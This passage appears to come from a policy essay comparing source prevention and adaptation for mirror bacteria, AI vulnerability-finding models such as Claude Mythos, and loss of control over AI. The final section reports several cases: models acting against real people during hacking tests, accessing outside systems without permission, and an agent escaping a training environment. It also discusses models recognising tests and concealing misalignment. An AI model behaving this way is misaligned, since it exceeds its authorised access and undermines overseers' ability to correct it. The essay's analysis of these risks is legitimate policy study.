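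**Medicines.** A few existing antibiotics should still work, because their molecules have no handedness or come in both forms, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. But antibiotics usually rely on the immune system to finish clearing an infection. If the immune system hardly responds to mirror bacteria, every patient would be like someone with a severe immune deficiency. Developers also could not produce a vaccine the way Pfizer and BioNTech quickly produced theirs against COVID-19. That vaccine contains mRNA, which the recipient's own cells use to make a protein from the virus, and those cells cannot make a mirror protein. Other kinds of vaccine might work, but in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO expects that they would be very difficult to develop, manufacture and distribute in time.

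To protect crops and ecosystems from mirror bacteria, plant breeders might engineer resistant crops, and biologists might release mirror phages, which would attack only those bacteria. Adamala and colleagues thought these measures very unlikely to be enough, because nobody could apply them throughout the world's ecosystems. The phages would also die off as their prey became scarce, which would let the surviving bacteria recover. According to the technical report, as Hanks quotes it in The Debrief, such measures have "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms".

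Scientists could make mirror bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient, so that they would die outside the laboratory. This would make an accident less likely, but evolution or human error could defeat the safeguard, and someone else could make a version without it. Physical containment also fails occasionally, as it did in Birmingham in 1978. Health officials can often stop an ordinary outbreak after an escape, but mirror bacteria might be impossible to remove once established.

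The worst scenario in the paper is lethal infection across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The authors could not rule it out, but they did not estimate its probability. Co-author Michael Kay said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*.

One estimate put the technology to create mirror bacteria at least a decade away. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, gives 10 to 30 years, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of up to 50. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, suggest that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten the wait, possibly with help from AI.

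The paper recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that they were not extraordinarily dangerous. It also recommended that governments not permit research with that goal and that funders announce they would not pay for it. It proposed research on detection and protection in case prevention failed, provided that this work was open and international and did not involve making mirror bacteria.

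### Meetings, statements and one funding rule

Scientists and officials have met often since then. In January 2025 Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting, and larger conferences followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Tokyo where Japanese researchers who work on artificial cells discussed regulation.

Many of these discussions involved the same people. People who co-wrote the *Science* paper set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has organized or supported several of the meetings. Cooper co-wrote the paper, and Sweere works for the fund. The most useful independent check came from Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, which supported the main findings after its own examination in 2025.

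Other institutions have been more cautious or less specific. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee mentioned the risks in a 2025 report, according to MacKenzie, Black and Pal's *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (2026). The American National Academies held a workshop at the fund's request and published *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) as proceedings, not as a consensus report, which would have carried the findings of an expert committee. Publishing the proceedings therefore did not amount to endorsing a ban.

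In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the US-based Nuclear Threat Initiative jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life. In March *Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board for the Secretary-General, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines.

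No treaty or national law appears to forbid creating mirror bacteria for peaceful research, though the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention would cover any made as weapons.

The closest thing to a binding rule is the American funding ban of July 2026, which covers mirror organisms but does not apply to laboratories that take no federal money. It also generally allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents. Cuéllar and colleagues want as many public and private funders as possible to make the same commitment, because otherwise a scientist could go to a funder that has not made it.

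### Where to draw the line

John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the 2024 paper, told *Nature* in 2025 that nearly everyone agrees creating mirror life is a very bad idea. There is more disagreement about how certain the danger is and how much other research should be restricted to prevent it.

*The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that mirror bacteria offer exciting opportunities as well as risks, and that discussion has focused on the risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports doubts about whether alarms and a moratorium are prudent so early. Notes from the British expert meeting record a remark that many of the risks will remain unknown unless mirror life comes into being.

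Some immune defences don't depend on molecular handedness, but nobody knows how far they could compensate for the failure of those that do. They might still control an infection if the defences work independently, but if each depends on the one before, a single failure could disable them all. Natural environments might also contain substances toxic to mirror cells, though the limited research so far suggests they are toxic only at unnaturally high concentrations.

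Researchers can study the risks of mirror bacteria without making one. They can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, or see how natural bacteria grow on mirror nutrients. If the results were reassuring, governments could relax the restrictions, whereas a mistaken decision to go ahead might be irreversible. Even someone who sees only a 1% chance of catastrophe could reasonably oppose making mirror bacteria, because the benefits are so small.

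The objection about useful research is stronger. Mirror molecules resist the enzymes that break down ordinary ones, so drugs made from them could last longer in the body. The molecules cannot reproduce, and WHO says they are not a focus of concern. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on making them for research or medicine, and want most work on artificial cells of normal handedness to continue. But rules often restrict more than intended. The American suspensions of 2025, for example, stopped work on tuberculosis.

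Adamala and colleagues would stop work before it produces a living organism, by preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would also consider monitoring purchases of some mirror ingredients, much as suppliers now screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to WHO, some scientists would stop earlier, at mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, so this limit could hold back medicine more if mirror proteins turn out to be valuable. A looser proposal in the British notes would have countries monitor research into self-replicating mirror cells and decide on safeguards case by case.

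Cuéllar and colleagues acknowledge that the red lines are still unclear. They also warn that some scientists have an interest in protecting their own research, so they want ethicists, industry and the public to take part in the decision. The lines are difficult to draw because progress in fields with quite different aims could make mirror life easier to create, as the science writer Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

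### Why agreement was easy

Hardly anyone had to give anything up to stop work on mirror bacteria. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two American grants for mirror cells, both from 2019, worth nearly $4 million together. That is less than 1% of the lowest cost estimate for a concerted effort. The European Union and China had also shown interest, but no research group is now known to be trying to make a mirror organism.

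Nobody sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria. Their clearest use would be to produce mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. In Groningen, by contrast, the Dutch state had to give up billions of euros a year, and halting superintelligence would require a far larger industry to give up far more.

Cuéllar and colleagues compare mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons. Governments began negotiating over nuclear weapons only after the United States had used them, and the countries that had them gained a strategic advantage. A mirror bacterium that spread around the world would threaten the country that made it as much as any other.

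The mirror bacteria case is therefore weak evidence that scientists would give up something profitable. Scientists reached the agreement before companies, careers or armies depended on the technology, and that may be the main reason they reached it at all.

### Can a norm last without enforcement?

At present, the norm against creating mirror bacteria holds largely because the work is expensive and difficult. A project would need specialists, funders willing to support it for years and probably a well-known institution, and any of them could refuse to take part. A scientist who ignored the norm would also risk the disapproval of most of the field.

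That protection will weaken if the work gets cheaper. Suppose 20 groups can eventually do the work, and each has an independent 5% chance of deciding that the danger is exaggerated and going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. The norm would work only if every group followed it, and it would have no effect on somebody who wanted to cause a catastrophe.

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that lasting prevention requires cooperation with China and other scientific powers. It argues that secrecy is infeasible because the materials and skills are available around the world, and destabilizing because a country that suspected a hidden programme might start its own. Openness would help, but governments would also need a way to check what laboratories were doing.

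Even detecting mirror bacteria would be hard. Attendees at the British meeting heard that current biological surveillance could not detect them because it recognizes only molecules with natural handedness. MacKenzie and colleagues propose using dyes that emit differently polarized light depending on whether they bind to natural or mirror molecules. The cameras and microscopes for detecting this light work in the laboratory, and the researchers could test the method on an unusual form of natural DNA that twists to the left. The method might support inspections and warn of a release, but it would do little to stop mirror bacteria once they had spread.

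The norm against making mirror bacteria can probably hold while the work remains a large, conspicuous project. It seems unlikely to hold indefinitely without laws that also cover privately funded work, so governments would do well to agree on such laws before mirror bacteria become easy to make.

### The five questions for mirror bacteria

No one has made mirror bacteria yet. The few groups that could try depend on funders and institutions that can refuse to support the work, but the number of such groups will probably grow.

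Banning only mirror bacteria would sacrifice very little. More would be lost if governments also restricted mirror molecules or research on ordinary artificial cells.

Medicines might save some patients and protect limited areas. No known defence could protect most wild species or keep mirror bacteria out of the environment permanently.

Mirror bacteria could evolve resistance to drugs and adapt to new food sources, even though they would not plan. People might also take more risks if they trusted built-in safeguards too much.

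Stopping mirror bacteria at their source should clearly take priority over reducing vulnerability to them. Some people might survive a release, and the worst fears may prove wrong, but nobody knows how to remove mirror bacteria from the world's soils and oceans, so there might be no second chance to prevent the damage.

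## AI models that find software flaws

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider steal data, or crash or take control of the machine. Security specialists call these mistakes vulnerabilities, a word with a broader meaning in disaster risk reduction. For decades only a few experts could find the serious ones, which gave everyone else some protection. By 2026 AI models could do much of this work.

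Unlike mirror bacteria, AI models that find software flaws already exist, and the people who repair software want them as much as attackers do. When the American company Anthropic built an unusually capable one, it temporarily withheld the model from the public while selected organizations used it to repair their systems.

### Who got access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with a programme that gave defenders access to it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in video software,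 in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Eleven partners received access at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, as did more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

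Most of the named partners were technology companies with large security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June, including power, water and healthcare organizations. They joined only a week before the public got a similar model.

That model, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

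Three days later the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, and the company disabled them for all customers to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor flaws that were already public and that other companies' models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

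Anthropic has since widened access in steps. In August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 without giving them direct use of the model. In October it offered three levels of access to security professionals who pass its checks. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of 50 hacking tasks on a related model, Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 for a user without special access, 46 for a user at the lowest level, and none for a user at the next level. The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and Anthropic still withholds the model's full hacking ability from most people.

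### Many flaws found, few fixed

The largest count of flaws comes from the partners' own systems, where Anthropic says they verified at least 129,000 between April and July. Anthropic rates more than 33,000 flaws as serious, counting both the partners' findings and its own. It considers that figure an undercount because only some partners answered its survey.

Outsiders can't check how many of those flaws the partners have repaired, because fixes companies make in their own software never appear in Anthropic's public records (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The few published examples are encouraging. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos.

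Open-source software is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a running count. Its models flag possible flaws, outside security firms check some of them, and the reports go to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Most of the May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

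| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Anthropic's May progress update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave three reasons for the low number of repairs. The programme was still early in the 90 days that developers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed those repairs. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked the company to send reports more slowly.

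By November the first reason explained much less than it had before. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the flaws reported by then would still have no known fix, apart from any duplicates that Anthropic later removed from its count. The shortage of people explains more. Business customers who used one of Anthropic's tools on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers took an average of two weeks to fix each serious flaw, and they had a long queue.

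VulnCheck, a security company, is harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compares just 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings. But maintainers had not yet heard about nearly 33,000 of these possible flaws, so nobody could have fixed them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) also traces the 217 to a separate ledger. Anthropic's main count of fixes for the same day was 629.

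VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is more persuasive. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. More than 3,200 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

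In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust figures they cannot check. The objection about trust is fair, especially for the figure of 129,000 flaws in partners' systems. Some independent evidence contradicts his view of Mythos's ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks, which is a related skill.

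No one knows whether the repairs have prevented attacks. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Developers may have fixed the rest in time, or most may never have been much use to attackers.

### Adaptation buffers

Anthropic said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the restriction had given defenders "a window of time". A year before Mythos, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner had described such a window in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She called it an adaptation buffer, the time between the first appearance of an AI capability and its wide availability.

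She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. They proposed tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of powerful models and building safeguards into them. This approach is called nonproliferation, after the policy of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

Toner objects that although training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a good laptop a couple of years later. A government can therefore find out who is building the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous computing centres. But to stop anyone from using AI to hack a power grid, it must watch more and more people, because the same ability runs on smaller and smaller equipment.

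She compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear nonproliferation has been workable partly because bomb-making never became that easy.

In Toner's alternative, a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its new model limits who can use it, which gives defenders time to prepare. They know what attackers will soon be able to do, because the cost of matching the model will fall until anyone can obtain something similar. For software, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest AI into defensive products before attackers have it, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

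Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release for a limited time, or by forecasting a dangerous ability earlier so that preparation starts before the model exists. Toner supports both measures. She does not extend the argument to AI that escapes human control, and she warns that if AI advances fast enough, the buffer may be too short to prevent a catastrophe.

### How long the buffer lasts

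The best sign that a buffer has ended is the release of a comparable open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall the copies people have made, whereas a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the cybersecurity gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in October 2026 on its page *Open-weight models*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to be shrinking.

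Applied to Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's estimate would put an open-weight equivalent in October or November 2026. This is only a rough guide, and Mythos may take longer to match because it was an unusually large advance and competitors had no access to study it. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

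Defenders get less than the full six or seven months for any one flaw. Suppose the buffer lasts 200 days and a model finds a flaw on day 60. If reviewers take 30 days to confirm it and maintainers take the usual maximum of 90 days to fix it, users have only 20 days to install the new version. A hospital that updates its systems twice a year would probably miss the deadline.

Faster repair matters more than a slightly longer restriction. Between May and November, open-source maintainers fixed about 100 of the reported flaws a month. At that rate, one more month of restriction would have allowed about 100 more fixes, while doubling the repair rate over seven months would have produced about 700 more. Clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years at the existing pace, though some of the reports are surely mistaken and need no fix.

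Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. A published fix that has not reached users may therefore leave them worse off than before. Anthropic plans to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shorter deadline should push maintainers to work faster, but it will expose the users of any project that cannot meet it.

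### Where society can intervene

The idea of adapting to AI's abilities as well as limiting them goes back at least to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues. They argued that controlling which models exist and who can use them blocks beneficial uses and gets harder as more companies become able to build models. They concluded that society should also reduce the harm an ability does once it has spread.

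Their framework follows a threat through five stages, from a model's development to the final damage. Measures at the first two stages change what AI can do or who has it, while those at the last three, which they call avoidance, defence and remedy, are adaptation. An attack on a regional power grid illustrates the stages for cyberterrorism, one of their cases.

| Stage | What happens | What could interrupt it |
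|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find serious flaws | Not training it, or removing the ability |
| Diffusion | More people gain access | Vetting users, keeping the parameters private |
| Harmful use | A group directs the model at the grid | Avoidance: criminal penalties, police work, closing suspicious accounts |
| First harm | The attack shuts down power stations | Defence: fixing flaws, keeping control systems off the internet |
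| Wider impact | Hospitals and water pumps lose electricity | Remedy: backup generators, manual controls, emergency aid |

Like Haddon's ten strategies, the list runs from the source of the hazard to the repair of the damage. Cyberterrorism leaves many chances to intervene, because attackers who get through one stage can still be stopped at the next. If vetting stopped half the potential attackers, the police stopped half of those who remained, and software repairs defeated half the attacks that followed, one attempt in eight would succeed. Backup generators would reduce the damage from that attack.

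Most of this was a proposal when Bernardi and colleagues wrote. At the diffusion stage, there are now vetted levels of access, and safeguards block most hacking requests. At the defence stage, Anthropic has added to its earlier donations a $35 million fund of credits for using its models to repair open-source software. Governments have at least issued warnings. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a call to action in June from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

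Remedy seems to have advanced the least. A bank can pay for a faster model, but a town needs someone to buy a generator and practise running the water pumps by hand. AI companies have little reason to fund that.

### Restricting releases or strengthening defences

The American journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI's dangers justify government restrictions on what companies may release. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, answered him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which quotes the main parts of his argument. The three agree that AI has so far affected jobs and growth much as earlier technologies did, but they disagree about misuse.

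Thompson believes that AI "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep products that are too dangerous off the market, though he does not specify which ones. His main reason is that AI can acquire abilities that even its developers did not expect. Older technologies also brought new risks, but people had a better idea of what a given machine could do.

Mythos is evidence for his point. Anthropic calls it a general-purpose model and attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. People can't build defences against an ability they don't know exists, so there is a good case for testing a model and withholding it until the results are clear.

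Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but the main techniques for building AI are public. One discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions all at once, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences. To keep the restrictions effective, the government would have to license models and ban open-weight releases, and it would need similar powers over each later dangerous technology.

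Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to spend money on resilience, including AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for experts who report flaws. They point out that for years automated tools have found flaws faster than any person could. Those tools were free to everyone, yet they mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. The parallel is imperfect because Mythos can also work out how to exploit the flaws it finds. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier transitions were painful, with 15-year-olds able for a time to bring down leading websites.

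Some writers worry about extraordinary government interventions. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, burdens companies that have not themselves caused the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. The government's order of June 2026 did all three, and it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it. Anthropic says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company supports a power to block unsafe models, but wants it to come from a law with clear standards.

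Still, the repair figures weigh against relying on resilience alone. After seven months of work with a powerful model and large subsidies, 88% of the reported open-source flaws still had no known fix. Even a fix protects nobody until users install it. There appear to be no public figures on how quickly hospitals, schools and utilities do so, and Kapoor and Narayanan list these among the places with the weakest defences. They blame this weakness on slow government and scattered responsibility, which money alone will not solve, as the strengthening of houses in Groningen showed.

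The lag between the leading models and open-weight ones is just as much a problem for Thompson's argument. If restricting the leading companies delays attackers by six or seven months, a hospital that needs three years to replace its old systems is still exposed for most of that time. A longer delay would require control over companies in other countries, including the Chinese developers of several leading open-weight models, and American law cannot stop them from publishing their models. Uren concludes that their progress has already made the debate about restricting Mythos moot.

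That goes a little too far, because even a few months let Mozilla and others make repairs before attackers had the same tools. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and Toner wants limited delays for the same reason. A short restriction is worth having when the developer has a plan for using the time. Most of the effort should go to people who can review reports, write fixes and install them, because defenders lack such people.

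### AI help with biological attacks

AI could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and Toner applies the adaptation buffer to that threat as well. Here too, the ability is fixed and gets cheaper to match over time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the safety group SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the risky biology tasks it received. The model was only a few months behind the leading closed models.

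The buffer helps much less in biology because defences take longer to build. A developer can fix a program once and send copies to millions of machines overnight, but the first COVID-19 vaccine took almost 11 months. A six-month buffer is also too short to build many vaccine factories or improve the air in most buildings. In biology, the same model also doesn't help both sides equally. A programmer can usually see from a description of a software flaw what to repair, but knowing how to make a virus more dangerous does not provide a cure.

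A failed defence against a pandemic would also do far more harm than one against a cyberattack. If freely available AI help added a 1% chance per year of an engineered pandemic as deadly as the first two years of COVID-19, which killed about 18 million people, each six months of delay would save 90,000 lives on average, even if nobody used the time to prepare. If the same help added a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack costing $10 billion, six months of delay would save an average of $50 million, which a company could easily lose by keeping a popular product off the market.

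Biological attackers face obstacles that hackers do not. Kapoor and Narayanan note that these attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can intervene at those points too, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. This weakens the case for relying on AI restrictions alone, but there is still a case for stronger ones because screening is incomplete and one successful attack could kill millions. Developers should withhold serious biological help for much longer than hacking ability, and governments have a better reason to require it. They should also expect open-weight models to catch up eventually, and start now on defences that take longer to build.

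### The five questions for software flaws

At first a single company controlled the hazard, and the American government could shut down its models almost immediately. Other developers can build similar models within months, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

A permanent ban would deprive defenders of one of their best tools, along with everything else these general-purpose models can do. A delay of a few months would do much less harm, particularly if defenders keep their access.

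Large companies can protect themselves fairly quickly. Volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot keep up with the reports of flaws, and many hospitals, schools and utilities will probably be even slower to install the fixes.

Attackers study each repair and look for systems that still lack it, or for a different flaw, so defenders can never finish the work.

Society can usually recover from a cyberattack. Organizations can restore data and replace machines, and although an attack on a power grid or a hospital can kill people, the rest of society survives and can learn from it. The main strategy should therefore be to reduce vulnerability, with restrictions at the source lasting long enough to give defenders a head start.

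## AI that escapes human control

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct them or shut them down. It differs from misuse, such as a hacker attacking a hospital with an AI model, because the hacker still decides what the model does. Most researchers who fear loss of control are thinking of superintelligence, which is AI that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task.

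Toner argues for adaptation buffers only as a defense against misuse. People have long experience with technologies that put stronger tools into the wrong hands, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. She is much less hopeful that adapting over time would work against such machines. If she is right, the alternative is to control what companies build.

### The argument for source prevention

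The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only a few developers can build the most capable AI systems.
2. A system more capable than its opponents could find a way round their defences.
3. If people lost control of such a system, they might never regain it.
4. The most important decision is therefore what companies build in the first place.

This argument has the same form as the earlier example of a hazard against which even the best defences achieve little. Whether AI resembles that example depends on how well each premise holds.

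Training a leading model takes a cluster that may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, as Toner notes, and few companies can afford one. So only a few developers are close to building a more capable model at any given time. But matching an existing model gets cheaper every year, so a dangerous level of ability would at first be within reach of one or two companies and later of many. Stopping the first developer gains time, but the rules would have to tighten as costs fell.

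**Getting round defences.** In 2026 several AI systems took actions that nobody had authorized. AISI (2026) reported that during its hacking tests in July, models had acted against real people unconnected with the tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models accessed outside organizations' systems without permission. In September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) escaped from a closed training environment, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

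The Claude incidents are weaker evidence than they may sound. The testers had asked the models to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. In Anthropic's four cases, they had also told Claude it was in a simulation, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the internet. Pursuing an assigned task too far is different from working against people over a long period. Still, instructions and closed environments, the simplest defences, sometimes fail even with systems that people can easily shut down.

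Losing control of a superintelligent system might be permanent, because the system could copy itself to other machines and anticipate attempts to remove it. But AI depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs, so a system that harmed them too early would also disable itself. This dependence protects people, though automated factories would reduce it.

Early failures may also be small enough to learn from. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training after the recent incidents. But people catch the systems that are bad at avoiding detection. A more capable system might behave well until it could escape human control, and the small failures would then have taught its developers little. Nobody can show that a loss of control would be permanent, but the argument depends only on a substantial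 chance that it would be.

Even if all three premises hold, they don't necessarily lead to a halt. Alignment is the AI equivalent of Haddon's strategy of changing a hazard's basic qualities. It means training AI systems to act as people intend and to accept correction. If companies could do this reliably, society could keep most of AI's benefits. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considered most models at the time fairly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. The author works at Anthropic and wrote this before the incidents of 2026.

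### METR's review of Anthropic

Some of the best outside evidence comes from METR, a research organization that tests what AI models can do and whether they might act harmfully. In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from its own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

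In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment.

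Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows why the distinction matters. The company claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that existing measures would prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the models' limited abilities and the belief that they are well aligned.

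Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a 2% chance that a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The risk of catastrophe is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, the risk is 2%, twenty times as high. To return to 0.1%, the developer would have to cut the chance of misalignment to 0.25% and demonstrate that it had done so.

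There is no evidence yet for such a small number. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

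METR's assessments suggest that the safety margin is shrinking. In March 2026, METR (2026) considered the risk from an earlier Claude model very low but not negligible. Its June progress report found it plausible that AI agents inside the leading companies could start a small unauthorized deployment. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. That section concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could leave people less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond.

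Outsiders are also limited in what they can check. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

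A finding that depends on a model's limited capabilities can become outdated with the next model. A government that waited for a bad review might receive it only after the company had begun using the model internally.

### A treaty to halt development

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to stop well before that point. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everybody. They propose a treaty under which all large collections of AI chips would move to sites that international inspectors can monitor. They suggest a cautious threshold of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous. They would also outlaw research into more efficient methods, and they want governments to be ready to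 destroy a data centre in a country that refuses to comply.

A treaty of this kind would be by far the most drastic measure in any of the five cases. It is still justified if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, but if the danger is much smaller, a military strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centre could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes a more limited demand. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The ban would not restrict existing AI, and it would put the burden of proof on developers. Cotra thinks little can be measured at present, so the ban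 would probably last a long time.

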